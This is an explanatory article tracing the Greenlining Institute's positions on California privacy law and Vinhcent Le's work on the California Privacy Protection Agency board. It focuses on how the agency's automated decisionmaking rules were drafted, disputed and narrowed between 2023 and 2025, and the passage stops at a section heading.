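# The Greenlining Institute, California Privacy Law and the California Privacy Protection Agency

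## California's privacy laws and Greenlining's positions on them, 2018 to 2020

The Greenlining Institute is a nonprofit organisation in Oakland, California, that campaigns for racial equity. Its name is a response to redlining, the practice of denying communities of colour loans and other services because of their race. "Redlining" refers to the red shading on old lending maps; the California Attorney General's *Housing Segregation* reproduces a 1939 map of Oakland by the federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation. John Gamboa and Bob Gnaizda formed a coalition around the opposite of redlining in 1979, and it became a formal institute on March 8, 1993, according to the Greenlining Institute's *Celebrating 30 Years of Greenlining for a Just Future* (2023). Much of its early work was pressing banks for lending commitments, such as a ten-year, $45 billion pledge from Wells Fargo in 1995.

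By its thirtieth anniversary, Greenlining was warning of "data-informed redlining", the worry that a company with enough personal data could produce the effects of redlining without a map. The company can use browsing history, purchases or location to decide who sees a job advert or who gets a loan and at what price, and the result can follow racial lines even if nobody at the company asks about race. Such concerns brought a group with roots in bank lending into debates over privacy law. One of its attorneys, Vinhcent Le, later sat on the first board of California's privacy agency.

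### The CCPA and its opt-outs

California's main consumer privacy law is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* call the first comprehensive law of its kind in the United States. According to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, it began as a ballot initiative, which its backers withdrew in June 2018 in return for a negotiated bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1760* (2019), a staff analysis of a later bill, lists what each side got from the deal. Consumers got a right to delete their data and separate protection for children, neither of which was in the initiative. Businesses got a chance to fix violations before facing penalties, the state Attorney General as the only public enforcer, much less exposure to private lawsuits,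 and permission to offer people money or discounts for their data.

From January 1, 2020, a Californian could ask a business what personal information it held, obtain a copy, request deletion, and tell the business to stop selling the information. The law reaches for-profit companies that do business in California and meet any one of three thresholds, which the agency now gives as:

- gross annual revenue of $26.625 million or more (the figure since January 2025);
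- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more California residents or households;
- earning at least half of annual revenue from selling or sharing residents' personal information.

The law's original thresholds were $25 million in revenue, 50,000 residents, households or devices, and half of revenue from selling data. The Attorney General clarified, in responses reported by the National Law Review, that the revenue test counts money earned anywhere, not just in California. The law generally doesn't cover nonprofits, government agencies, or small landlords who screen tenants with software.

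The central right, to stop the sale of personal data, is an opt-out, so it protects people only after they tell a business to stop. They have to know that a company holds their data, find the "Do Not Sell" link, send the request, and repeat the process for each company. It is hard even to know which data brokers hold their data, because brokers sell information about people they have never dealt with. Consumer Reports told the Assembly committee that the task would probably be too burdensome for many consumers, if not most. The legislature reversed the default for children, so a business may not sell the data of someone it knows is under 16 without permission from the child or, if the child is under 13, from a parent.

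Browsers can now send an automatic opt-out signal, the Global Privacy Control, which covered businesses must honor, according to the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*. This removes much of the work of opting out for people who know to turn it on. But people still cannot sue a company for ignoring their opt-out, because the law allows private suits only for certain data breaches.

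The CCPA also forbids businesses from charging people more for using their privacy rights, but it allows a price difference that reasonably relates to the value of the consumer's data. So someone who keeps their data private may pay more than someone who gives it up.

### AB 1760, "Privacy for All"

Greenlining has no known statement in its own name about the CCPA from 2018 or 2019. Its earliest known position on the law is its support for AB 1760, a 2019 bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks of Oakland that would have rewritten most of it. *Wicks’ AB 1760 “Privacy for All” to Expand Consumer Protections* (2019), from Wicks' office, lists Greenlining among the groups due to join her in Sacramento to announce the bill. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California's *New Bill Protects Privacy, Personal Safety, and Financial Security* lists Greenlining as a supporter, and a later ACLU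 of California press release counts it among the sponsors. "Sponsor" is probably too strong, because the committee's staff named only three co-sponsors (the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse) and did not include Greenlining in their list of registered supporters.

The bill started small. Its first text, from February 22, 2019, only corrected typographical errors, and Wicks turned it into a wholesale replacement of the CCPA on April 4, as the law firm Alston & Bird recounts. By the time the committee's staff analysed it, the main changes were these:

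- A business would need a person's permission before sharing their information with others, whether or not money changed hands. The CCPA covered only "sale", and the ACLU complained that companies like Facebook said they merely shared data.
- A business could collect and keep only what it reasonably needed to provide the service a person had asked for, with exceptions such as fraud prevention.
- District attorneys, city attorneys and county counsels could bring cases alongside the Attorney General, and businesses would lose their 30 days to cure a violation.
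- A business could no longer offer discounts for data or charge more to people who withheld it.

The April 4 version would also have let consumers sue over any violation. Wicks removed that provision on April 12 (California Legislature, 2019), so the bill lost one of its strongest enforcement tools before any committee voted on it.

A coalition of advertising associations told the committee that if companies had to ask permission, people would face endless consent boxes and stop paying attention to them. It also said that free services would put up paywalls, which would hurt poorer Californians most. The objection to consent boxes is fair against a law that relies on permission alone, because answering them also takes people's time. It is weaker against AB 1760, which would have limited data collection regardless of what people clicked.

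The committee's staff had a different complaint, that AB 1760 would undo most of what businesses got from the CCPA bargain less than a year after lawmakers struck it and before the law even took effect. The bill would also have delayed the CCPA by a year, to January 2021, which the staff thought might give Congress time to override the law.

The bill never reached a vote. On April 22, Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told the coalition in *Update on A.B. 1760* (2019) that Wicks was making it a two-year bill, which meant it could return in 2020. No other member of the privacy committee had publicly supported it. Ed Chau, who chaired the committee and had written the CCPA bill, announced the withdrawal at the hearing the next day. The law firm Severson & Werson judged that this effectively killed the bill, and it did not become law.

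### What Proposition 24 added

The next attempt to strengthen the CCPA bypassed the legislature. Californians for Consumer Privacy, the group behind the 2018 initiative, put Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), on the November 2020 ballot. The CPRA amended the CCPA to give people rights to correct inaccurate information and to limit how businesses use sensitive information, which includes health, precise location, race and ethnicity. It also extended the right to opt out of sale to cover "sharing" for targeted advertising. Like the opt-out, the right to limit takes effect only when a consumer asks.

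The larger change in *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020) was a new regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, with a guaranteed budget of $10 million a year after the first year, adjusted for the cost of living. Five members govern the agency. The Governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, for at most eight consecutive years. They may not seek or take instructions from others, including any advocacy group they come from.

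The agency can investigate on a sworn complaint or on its own initiative, audit businesses, subpoena records, and impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional or involves a minor. It shares enforcement with the Attorney General, who can ask it to stand aside. It also took over writing rules under the CCPA. The board can let the chair or executive director act between meetings on other matters, but it may not delegate rulemaking. The agency must seek to balance stronger consumer privacy with attention to the impact on businesses.

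Proposition 24 also ordered rules on automated decisionmaking technology, or ADMT. A single clause calls for regulations on people's rights to get information about how a business uses ADMT, which includes profiling, and to opt out of that use. It requires businesses that receive an access request to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and a description of the likely outcome for the consumer. The clause was section 1798.185(a)(16) of the Civil Code in the 2020 text and is now section 1798.185(a)(15), the number the California Privacy Protection Agency uses in its replies to public comments. The number probably changed when the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3286* (2024) amended that section. Proposition 24 did not define ADMT, and how much the clause permits was later disputed.

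A neighbouring clause required the agency to mandate risk assessments for businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to privacy or security. These businesses must weigh the benefits of the use against the risks to consumers, and the stated goal is to restrict or prohibit uses where the risks are greater. The requirement applies whether or not consumers opt out.

### Why Greenlining took no position

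In its 2020 ballot guide, the Greenlining Institute recommended a yes or no vote on seven of eight propositions and took "NO POSITION" on the other, Proposition 24. Greenlining credited the measure with funding a privacy agency, letting people correct their data, limiting profiling and the use of sensitive information such as race, punishing negligent companies, and making it harder for lobbyists to weaken the law later.

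Greenlining objected that many of the protections depended on people reading the fine print or taking the time to opt out at every new site. It also objected that companies could still set prices by how much data a customer shared, so people who shared less would pay more. Both objections reflected a different aim, which was protection from data-driven discrimination "regardless of whether we opt out or in". The short version in Greenlining's press release kept this aim but dropped the objection about prices, which suggests that the aim mattered more.

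Greenlining wanted a limit on discrimination itself, which went further than the permission rule in AB 1760. If a lender's model rejects applicants from Black neighbourhoods at a higher rate, an applicant who agreed to the use of their data is no better off than one who never had the choice. Proposition 24, however, mostly offered control over information.

Other civil rights groups did take sides on Proposition 24. The California NAACP supported it. Its president, Alice Huffman, said in Yes on Prop 24's *Prop 24 "Will Stop Companies from Using Online Racial Profiling"* that the measure would let consumers stop companies from profiling them by race online. The ACLU and Color of Change, a racial justice group, opposed it. The ACLU of Southern California objected mainly that the measure put the burden of privacy on individuals, through opt-outs and higher prices, and that working families and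 marginalised communities could not carry that burden.

The two sides disagreed less about the facts than their votes suggest. Huffman argued that consumers could stop the profiling, and the ACLU replied, in effect, that the people most exposed to it would seldom be able to. Whether a right that few people use is worth having depends a good deal on the alternative, and after AB 1760 the legislature seemed unlikely to offer a better one. Partly for that reason, Consumer Reports, at first neutral, came to support a yes vote, though it still wanted a law that protects people by default.

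Some of the ACLU's narrower claims look doubtful. It argued that Proposition 24 made pay-for-privacy worse, but Consumer Reports compared the texts and found no meaningful change from the CCPA. Greenlining wrote that the measure would "continue to allow" such pricing, which fits Consumer Reports' finding. The ACLU also warned that companies would be free to ignore browser-wide opt-out signals, but the Attorney General and the agency now tell businesses that they must honour them.

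Voters approved Proposition 24 in November 2020, by about 56 per cent to 44. The rights to correct data and to limit the use of sensitive data took effect on January 1, 2023. The right to opt out of automated decisions did not take effect then, because the measure had left it to rules that the new agency had not yet written.

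## Vinhcent Le on the agency's board, 2021 to 2025

The job of writing those rules fell to a board that California's leaders named on March 17, 2021. Assembly Speaker Anthony Rendon used his one appointment on Vinhcent Le, then a technology equity attorney at Greenlining. The California Attorney General's Office's *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* (2021) lists the other four:

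- Jennifer Urban, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, whom Governor Gavin Newsom chose as chair;
- Chris Thompson, a government relations executive at LA 2028, also Newsom's choice;
- Angela Sierra, a former senior official in the state Department of Justice, whom Attorney General Xavier Becerra chose;
- Lydia de la Torre, a privacy law professor at Santa Clara University and the Senate's choice.

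Le had worked at Greenlining on broadband access, laptops for low-income students, consumer privacy and algorithmic bias. A board seat was part-time, and the Governor's appointees received $100 a day. De la Torre was leaving her law firm to take her seat, but the announcement described Greenlining as Le's current employer and mentioned no plan for him to leave.

### His work on algorithmic bias

A month before his appointment, Le and Gissela Moya, a Greenlining fellow, had written the Greenlining Institute's *Algorithmic Bias Explained* (2021), a guide for advocates and policymakers. They argued that bias usually comes from choices developers and users make, such as what a system predicts and which data it learns from, rather than from intent to discriminate.

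Their healthcare example shows how this can happen even with an accurate model. A hospital system chose patients for extra care by ranking their predicted medical costs. Black patients typically used less healthcare than white patients, partly because they had less money and poorer access to care, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to qualify for the same help.

Le and Moya also described systems that worked badly. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's software accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and auditors later found that only 8 per cent of its fraud findings were upheld on appeal. Le and Moya argued that people who lose benefits this way need a real chance to understand and contest the decision.

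Their main recommendations were:

- laws requiring impact assessments and data audits for automated systems used in employment, education, insurance, banking, healthcare, housing and public agencies;
- more money and technical staff for regulators, who should be able to investigate algorithms and penalise companies;
- a duty on companies to measure outcomes by race and other protected characteristics, with legal protection for some uses of that data to correct bias;
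- "algorithmic greenlining", meaning public algorithms designed to direct investment to disadvantaged communities.

The third idea is the least intuitive, because many companies keep race out of their models to avoid lawsuits. Le and Moya argued that these models can still infer race from a ZIP code or browsing history. They cited an experiment in which a race-aware admissions model could admit twice as many Black students as a race-blind one without lowering the class's predicted grades.

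The recommendations did not include a right to opt out. That fits Greenlining's complaint about Proposition 24, that people should be protected whether or not they opt out. On the board, however, Le had to work from a law that required opt-out rights. The part of the law closest to his own proposals was the risk assessment, which a business must carry out even if no consumer asks for it.

### The drafting subcommittee

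California's open-meeting law stops board members from drafting text together in private. A subcommittee of two, Le and de la Torre, therefore handled the early drafting and worked on the ADMT rules with the agency's staff for about two years. Other members could not give staff suggestions on a draft while the subcommittee held it.

Ashkan Soltani, executive director of the California Privacy Protection Agency, recalled in its *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024) that a first call for comments in September 2021 brought in about 1,500 pages. Two days of public sessions followed in 2022, one of them on automated decisions. Soltani estimated that 90 per cent of the comments came from lobby and advocacy groups, many of them from industry.

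The first ADMT draft reached the board on December 8, 2023. CalMatters, in reporting carried by LAist, later wrote that Le led the drafting of the AI rules, but the transcripts suggest that the work was more shared. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2023), the subcommittee was to present its own draft on risk assessments that day, while staff were to present the ADMT text. De la Torre, who had worked on the ADMT text with Le, explained that it was a staff draft, which the subcommittee had sent forward early to save time. Three months later she stressed that the subcommittee had never approved it. She did not endorse the draft, while Le was its most active defender on the board.

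### Le and Mactaggart in March 2024

By then Jeffrey Worthe and Alastair Mactaggart had replaced two of the first five members, Thompson and Sierra. Mactaggart, a property developer, founded Californians for Consumer Privacy, led the 2018 initiative that produced the CCPA and wrote Proposition 24, according to CalPrivacy. Despite that record, he became the main opponent of these privacy rules.

The board considered a revised draft on March 8, 2024. The draft covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, meaning that a person used the tool's output as a key factor. Le said he was "a little unhappy" with some of the staff's changes but accepted them as a compromise. He worried most that this test could become "a big loophole", because a company could claim that its tool had not substantially facilitated a decision.

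He suggested more examples, or a rule of thumb under which a tool would probably count if about four-fifths of decisions matched its output. If a recruiter followed a screening tool's advice on 80 of 100 applicants, for instance, the employer would have trouble calling the tool a minor influence. Investigators could measure how often decisions matched, but a high rate wouldn't prove reliance, because a careful recruiter with a good tool might agree with it 80 times out of 100 without relying on it.

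Mactaggart thought the same test was far too broad. He argued that people in business routinely look at software output before making decisions, so the draft would cover practically all software and force every covered business to do a risk assessment. He gave the example of a lender who reads a credit report before granting a loan, but Neelofer Shaikh, a staff attorney, pointed out that the CCPA already exempts information covered by the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. Earlier in the debate, Urban had reminded him that the draft covered only significant decisions. Mactaggart had answered that these amounted to "the economy", since they included housing, finance, education, employment and healthcare.

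Le agreed, and thought this was the reason to have the rules. He said people trying to move up had felt shut out of those fields, and that California's racial wealth gap made biased systems most harmful there. He considered using someone's data to make a decision about them a privacy matter in itself, so an inaccurate or biased decision was a privacy harm. Mactaggart replied that a fairer society was a worthy aim but that the law was about privacy. He said people could already see and correct their information, and he didn't see how a small firm harmed anyone's privacy by buying ordinary software.

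Proposition 24 supports each of them on a different point. Its clause on risk assessments covers only processing that poses a significant risk to privacy or security, so Mactaggart has a reasonable argument that an unfair decision isn't enough to require one. The clause on automated decisions has no such limit. Mactaggart said its language came from European law, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but the clause voters approved does not include the word "solely".

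They also disagreed about Colorado's privacy law, which Mactaggart preferred. He said it did not let people opt out if a human was involved in the decision. Le thought California's draft came close to this, since a business could refuse an opt-out if it let people appeal to a qualified human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision, though he would have preferred a plain opt-out. Mactaggart objected that Colorado's law did not cover such decisions, while California's rules would cover everything and then add exceptions. The difference matters because a business relying on the appeal exception would still have to notify people beforehand and explain the decision on request.

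De la Torre also worried that so many notices might turn into "wallpaper" that nobody read. She opposed giving people the right to keep their data out of the training of automated systems, because systems trained on too little data could be biased. Le had supported that right but did not insist on it. He said that one person opting out would hardly change a dataset, but that accuracy could suffer if a whole demographic group did.

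### The votes of March and November 2024

Le argued for moving ahead partly on tactical grounds. Industry sends most of the comments, so a broad draft would attract plenty of advice on how to narrow it, while few groups had the resources to argue for widening a narrow one. Cuts would also lower the estimated cost of the rules, while additions would raise it. He said he had asked industry for better wording for three years and rarely received any, but that formal comments could change his mind about the scope. He already conceded that the draft might go too far in covering "access to" essential opportunities, which could include whether someone saw an advert.

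De la Torre wanted a two-month delay, a new subcommittee that included Mactaggart, and feedback from the governor's office. She expected a lawsuit and thought the agency would struggle to defend rules that Mactaggart, who wrote Proposition 24, had voted against. Her concern was reasonable, since opponents could quote his dissent in court. But voters had enacted the measure's text, and his interpretation of it did not bind the board. Mactaggart himself said he wasn't "that special". Le said that all votes were equal and warned that he might vote against narrower rules.

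The board voted 3–2 to advance the draft, with Le, Urban and Worthe in favour and Mactaggart and de la Torre against. Mactaggart objected that the draft was overly broad and strayed from the statute. De la Torre was mainly concerned about the legal risk of going forward on a divided vote. The board was only telling staff to prepare the paperwork for formal rulemaking, including an economic analysis, and Worthe described the decision as a way to get more feedback.

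Le also won one change that day. Businesses were to send the agency short versions of their risk assessments, and he asked that these list the safeguards a company had in place, so that outsiders could see whether it had tested its system. No member objected, and staff agreed to add this, with an exception for details that could compromise security.

Staff had hoped to start formal rulemaking in July 2024, but the board did not vote to begin until November 8. By then Drew Liebert, a former chief of staff to the Senate majority leader, had replaced de la Torre, as IAPP's *New member of the CPPA board appointed* reports. The vote was 4–1, with Mactaggart opposed because he still thought the rules reached too far. Soltani announced his resignation at the same meeting but gave the board no clear reason for it, according to Privacy World's *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2024).

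### Le's departure and his successors

Le was still a member on January 27, 2025, when the board met in closed session to discuss hiring a new executive director, according to a transcript from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025). He left the board around the end of that month, before the public comment period closed. The agency had extended that period to February 19 because of the Los Angeles wildfires. Le had wanted to start with a broad draft and cut it later, but he did not get to vote on the cuts.

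Some advocates say that Le was removed, while CalMatters called it a "departure". Both could be true, since Robert Rivas, who had succeeded Rendon as Speaker, could replace Le without giving a reason. He is not known to have given one in public. Le left in the middle of a contested rulemaking, so it is plausible that the rules were a factor. But turnover was normal on this board, and of the first five members only Urban and Le had stayed until 2025.

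It is also unclear when Le left Greenlining and where he worked next. An undated Greenlining page lists him as interim director of economic equity, a more senior post than the one he held in 2021. Greenlining also published an article under his name about a court ruling on admissions policies, apparently the Supreme Court's decision of June 2023. He therefore probably worked there for much of the time he was drafting the rules. The label "Greenlining attorney" may have been out of date by 2025. An advocacy group's praise or criticism of him is hard to weigh without knowing whether he worked for that group.

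Rivas gave the seat to Brandie Nonnecke, founding director of the CITRIS Policy Lab, a technology policy centre, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*. In December 2025 he appointed Nicole Ozer, and the agency announced her appointment on January 12, 2026, in *Assembly Speaker's Office Appoints Nicole Ozer to the CPPA Board* (CalPrivacy, 2026). The Speaker appoints only one board member (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2022), so Le, Nonnecke and Ozer held the same seat in turn.

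## What the rules on automated decisions require and how they were narrowed

About three months after Le left, the board narrowed the rules he had helped to draft. At a meeting on May 1, 2025, staff of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) proposed significant changes to the published text, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). The board voted to open the new version to public comment until June 2, the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) reports. The most important change was to the definition of ADMT. If a tool falls outside the definition, the business using it doesn't have to give people notice, an opt-out or an explanation.

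### Four versions of the definition

The CPPA's first draft, *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023), was the broadest. It covered any software that processed personal information to make a decision, execute one or "facilitate human decisionmaking". It set no minimum for how much the software had to contribute to a decision and did not exempt everyday programs, so a spreadsheet that a manager consulted before choosing whom to promote could count.

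In March 2024 the agency switched to the "key factor" test that Le and Mactaggart argued over. The CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024) gave the example of a person who relies mainly on a tool's score to make a significant decision. Spreadsheets, calculators and similar software fell outside the definition unless a business used them that way.

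The CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), which opened formal rulemaking that November, kept this test and added two examples. A business uses ADMT if it analyses its best managers' data, looks for junior employees with the same characteristics and promotes them, even if it does all this in a spreadsheet. A manager who uses a spreadsheet to add up the scores that colleagues gave each employee is not using ADMT, because the spreadsheet only organises human judgements. The text did not include Le's suggestion of a four-fifths rule of thumb.

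The May 2025 version, which became final, covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking. Under the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), the second phrase means that a business uses a tool's output to make a decision without human involvement. For a review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the tool's output and use it to make the decision;
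- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A manager who approves a list of rejections without opening the files fails the second condition, so the tool is still ADMT. But the conditions govern how a person reviews a decision and don't limit how much the tool influences it. A recruiter who studies each file and still gives the score the most weight can meet all three. The 2024 texts would have covered that recruiter's tool, but the final rules do not. The newer test is easier to apply because a company can document its training and review procedures more easily than it can show how much a score influenced a reviewer.

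### What else the agency cut

The November 2024 text attached duties to three kinds of activity: significant decisions, "extensive profiling" and the training of certain tools. The final rules on ADMT apply only to significant decisions. The main losses were these:

- Businesses would have had to let people opt out of profiling for behavioural advertising in all circumstances, including adverts based only on what they did on the company's own website. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, thought that removing this dramatically limited the scope of the rules. People can still opt out of the sale and sharing of their data, so the loss mainly concerns how a company uses data it collected itself.
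- Profiling people by systematic observation in shops, parks and other public places no longer triggers ADMT duties. In March 2024 the agency had used the example of a grocery chain that tracks shoppers' phones over wifi.
- Profiling workers, students and job applicants in this way no longer triggers ADMT duties either, though it can still require a risk assessment.
- People lost the right to keep their data out of the training of automated systems, which Le had supported and de la Torre had opposed.
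- Businesses no longer have to notify people after an adverse decision. The 2024 texts gave a business 15 business days to tell someone that it had used ADMT to refuse them a loan or dismiss them, for example, and that they could ask how it worked.

The list of significant decisions also became shorter, dropping insurance, criminal justice (such as posting bail bonds), and essential goods and services such as groceries, medicine and fuel. Decisions about "access to" the listed services were also removed, a provision Le had conceded might go too far. The final rules state that advertising is not a significant decision.

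The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed the term "artificial intelligence", explaining that this would simplify implementation. It rejected a commenter's fear that companies could escape the rules by calling their algorithms AI. The agency seems right, because the definition of ADMT covers "any technology" that meets the test. The change had more effect on risk assessments. The March 2024 draft required an assessment for training a system that could operate as a generative model, such as a large language model, or produce deepfakes, but the final rules list neither use.

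In a less visible cut, the final rules dropped the whole section on testing. The 2024 drafts would have required businesses that used facial recognition, emotion recognition and similar tools for significant decisions or extensive profiling to evaluate whether the tools worked as intended and whether they discriminated against protected groups. A business that bought such a tool could have reviewed the seller's evaluation instead. The section was one of the parts closest to the audits that Le and Moya had recommended in 2021, and it would have protected people whether or not they opted out.

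The final rules are stricter than the earlier drafts in one respect: they omit an exception that let a business refuse an opt-out if it needed the tool for security, fraud prevention or physical safety.

### What a business must do under the final rules

The CPPA's final rules on automated decision-making technology cover its use in significant decisions, which are those that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or contracting work, or healthcare. Employment includes hiring, pay, the assignment of work, promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal. Education includes admissions, diplomas and expulsions. A landlord's system that turns someone away only because no apartment is vacant does not make a significant decision.

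If the decision is significant, the business must give people a notice before it uses the tool. The notice has to come at or before the point when the business collects the data it plans to process, or before the new use if it already holds the data. It must explain in plain language:

- the specific purpose of the tool;
- the right to opt out, or else how to appeal or which exception the business relies on;
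- the right to ask how the business used the tool on them;
- the ban on retaliating against people who use their privacy rights;
- how the tool works, which categories of data affect its output and how the business uses that output;
- how the business will decide about people who opt out, if they can.

The business may leave trade secrets and details that would compromise security out of its explanation of how the tool works. The notice and access sections of the November 2024 text had no exemption for trade secrets. The first draft also required businesses to disclose whether anyone had evaluated the tool for validity, reliability and fairness, and with what result. The agency dropped that requirement in March 2024.

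A business must offer at least two ways to opt out, including a link to a form if it deals with people online. It cannot require people to create an account or verify their identity to opt out. If someone opts out before the business starts processing their data with the tool, the business must not start. If they opt out later, it must stop within 15 business days and tell its service providers to do the same. The 2024 texts also barred the business from keeping or using data that the tool had already processed, but the final rules do not. Opting out late may therefore do little to help someone the tool has already rejected.

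There are three exceptions to the right to opt out:

- The business lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the tool's output, analyse it with other relevant information and consider whatever the person submits in support of the appeal.
- The business uses the tool for hiring or admissions, solely to assess how well someone can do the job or the course. The tool must work for that purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate.
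- The business uses the tool solely to assign work or set pay, under the same conditions about performance and discrimination.

A business can refuse an opt-out from automated decisions about loans, housing, healthcare, promotions and dismissals only if it offers an appeal. But in hiring, an employer can refuse both an opt-out and an appeal if its tool meets the conditions.

The agency rewrote those conditions in 2025. The earlier version required an employer to have evaluated the tool, or reviewed the seller's evaluation, and to have put safeguards in place. The final version requires that the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. This is stricter in one respect, because a careful evaluation is no defence if the tool unlawfully discriminates. But an employer can now rely on the exception without testing the tool, and an applicant has no easy way to find out whether it meets the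 conditions.

After the decision, people can ask for an explanation. The business must give the specific purpose, the logic of the tool, the outcome, and how it used the output to reach that outcome. The explanation must let the person understand how the tool processed their data. The 2024 texts required a business to disclose the output itself and the key parameters behind it, but under the final rules the explanation "may include" them. An applicant could therefore learn how the scoring works without learning their own score. The exemptions for trade secrets and security apply here too.

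### How the risk assessment differs

Unlike the opt-out and the explanation, a risk assessment does not depend on anyone asking for it, and the business has to complete it before it starts. The duty also covers more than automated decisions. The CPPA's final rules require an assessment for any of these activities:

- selling or sharing personal information;
- processing sensitive personal information, with some exceptions for payroll and benefits;
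- using ADMT for a significant decision;
- drawing automated conclusions about workers, students or applicants from systematic observation of them;
- drawing automated conclusions about people from their presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic, food pantry, union office or place of worship;
- using personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train facial recognition, emotion recognition and similar technology.

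The rules give unlawful discrimination and lost economic opportunities as examples of privacy harms the business may consider. Le therefore partly won his argument with Mactaggart about biased decisions.

The rules are less clear about what happens when the risks outweigh the benefits. The 2024 drafts had a section headed "Prohibition Against Processing If Risks to Consumers' Privacy Outweigh Benefits". The final version changes the heading to "Goal of a Risk Assessment" and, like Proposition 24, treats the prohibition only as a goal, which gives the agency a weaker basis for ordering a business to stop.

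The public does not automatically see the assessments. Each business sends the agency a summary that gives the number of assessments it did, the activities and types of data they covered, and an executive's statement under penalty of perjury that the business did them. Le had wanted the summary to list the company's safeguards, but the rules don't require this. The full reports do list safeguards, and a business must hand them over within 30 days if the agency or the Attorney General demands them. Even the full reports need not record the benefits and harms that the business identified, which makes it harder for a regulator to check how the business weighed them.

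The narrower definition of ADMT also limits when these assessments are required. If an employer's reviewers meet the three conditions for human involvement, using a scoring tool does not by itself require an assessment.

### A hiring tool under each version

Suppose an employer covered by the CCPA receives 1,000 applications. Its software scores all of them and rejects 900, which no person reviews. A recruiter then reads the other 100 files with their scores and decides whom to hire.

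| Version | Does it cover the 900? | Does it cover the 100? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 ("facilitate") | Yes, the tool makes the decision | Yes, the score helps the recruiter decide |
| March and November 2024 ("substantially facilitate") | Yes, the tool replaces a human decision | Yes, if the score is a key factor |
| May 2025 and final ("substantially replace") | Yes, no person is involved | No, if the recruiter meets all three conditions |

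The answer for the 100 under the 2024 texts is less certain than it appears in the table. Those texts counted all profiling as ADMT, and a score that predicts someone's performance at work is profiling. A regulator could therefore have argued that the texts covered all 100, whatever weight the recruiter gave the score. The final rules removed this argument by counting only profiling that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision as ADMT.

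All four versions of the rules cover the 900, but the exceptions grew and left them with fewer rights. In the first draft, an employer could refuse an opt-out only for security or safety reasons, or if it had no other reasonable way to provide what the applicant had asked for. The agency's example of the last exception was a job-matching service that had to screen thousands of résumés within a few hours. An employer with 1,000 applications and several weeks to read them would probably not have qualified. From March 2024 the employer could refuse if it had evaluated the tool and adopted safeguards, and under the final rules it can refuse if the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

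The employer probably cannot use this exception if the software's score also reflects how likely an applicant is to look for another job or join a union, because the rules exclude both from "performance at work". The employer would then have to offer an opt-out or an appeal.

If the exception applies, the 900 get only the notice before use and, if they ask, an explanation. They will not automatically be told after the rejection that they can ask for one. The first draft required employers to tell rejected job applicants this, but the 2024 texts excluded those applicants from the notice, and the final rules dropped it entirely.

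In practice the employer has to notify all 1,000 people about the tool, because it must give notice by the time it collects their data, when it cannot yet know whom the software will reject. But it could later refuse to explain their scores to the 100, on the ground that a person made the decision about them.

The employer could avoid the ADMT rules altogether by having someone review the 900 as well. At two minutes a file, that would take 30 hours. The rules set no minimum time for a review, so the work required depends on how strictly the agency interprets "review and analyze". If it accepts a quick look at each score and résumé, avoiding the rules will take little work. If it expects real analysis, some employers may find it easier to comply with the rules.

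### Adoption and legal status

The board adopted the rules unanimously on July 24, 2025, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025). IAPP reported that the text had hardly changed since May, although the board had received hundreds more comments. Mactaggart, who had voted against the earlier drafts, now wanted to move forward and reduce uncertainty for businesses. He told the meeting that "nothing is written in stone" and that the board could revisit anything that proved unworkable.

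The agency sent the package to the California Office of Administrative Law on August 8. The office approved it on September 22, with an effective date of January 1, 2026, according to its *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025).

Businesses have longer to meet some of the requirements. The CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* and the text of the rules give these dates:

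- From January 1, 2026, a business must complete a risk assessment before it starts any new activity that requires one.
- By January 1, 2027, a business that uses ADMT for significant decisions must comply with the rules on notice, opt-outs and access.
- By December 31, 2027, a business must assess activities that it began before 2026 and still continues.
- By April 1, 2028, it must send the agency its first summary, covering assessments from 2026 and 2027.

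The CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations* still listed the rulemaking as complete in June 2026. On that timetable, Californians will first be able to use the right to opt out of automated decisions more than six years after they voted for Proposition 24.

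## The dispute over how far the rules should reach

Before and after the May 2025 cuts, business groups, legislators and the governor pressed the agency to narrow its rules, while unions, privacy groups and civil rights groups pressed it to keep them broad. They argued about whether Proposition 24 allowed the rules, what the rules would cost, and whether a human reviewer protects people from a faulty or biased tool. Greenlining's main contribution was a letter of June 2, 2025, on the last question.

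### Whether Proposition 24 allowed the rules

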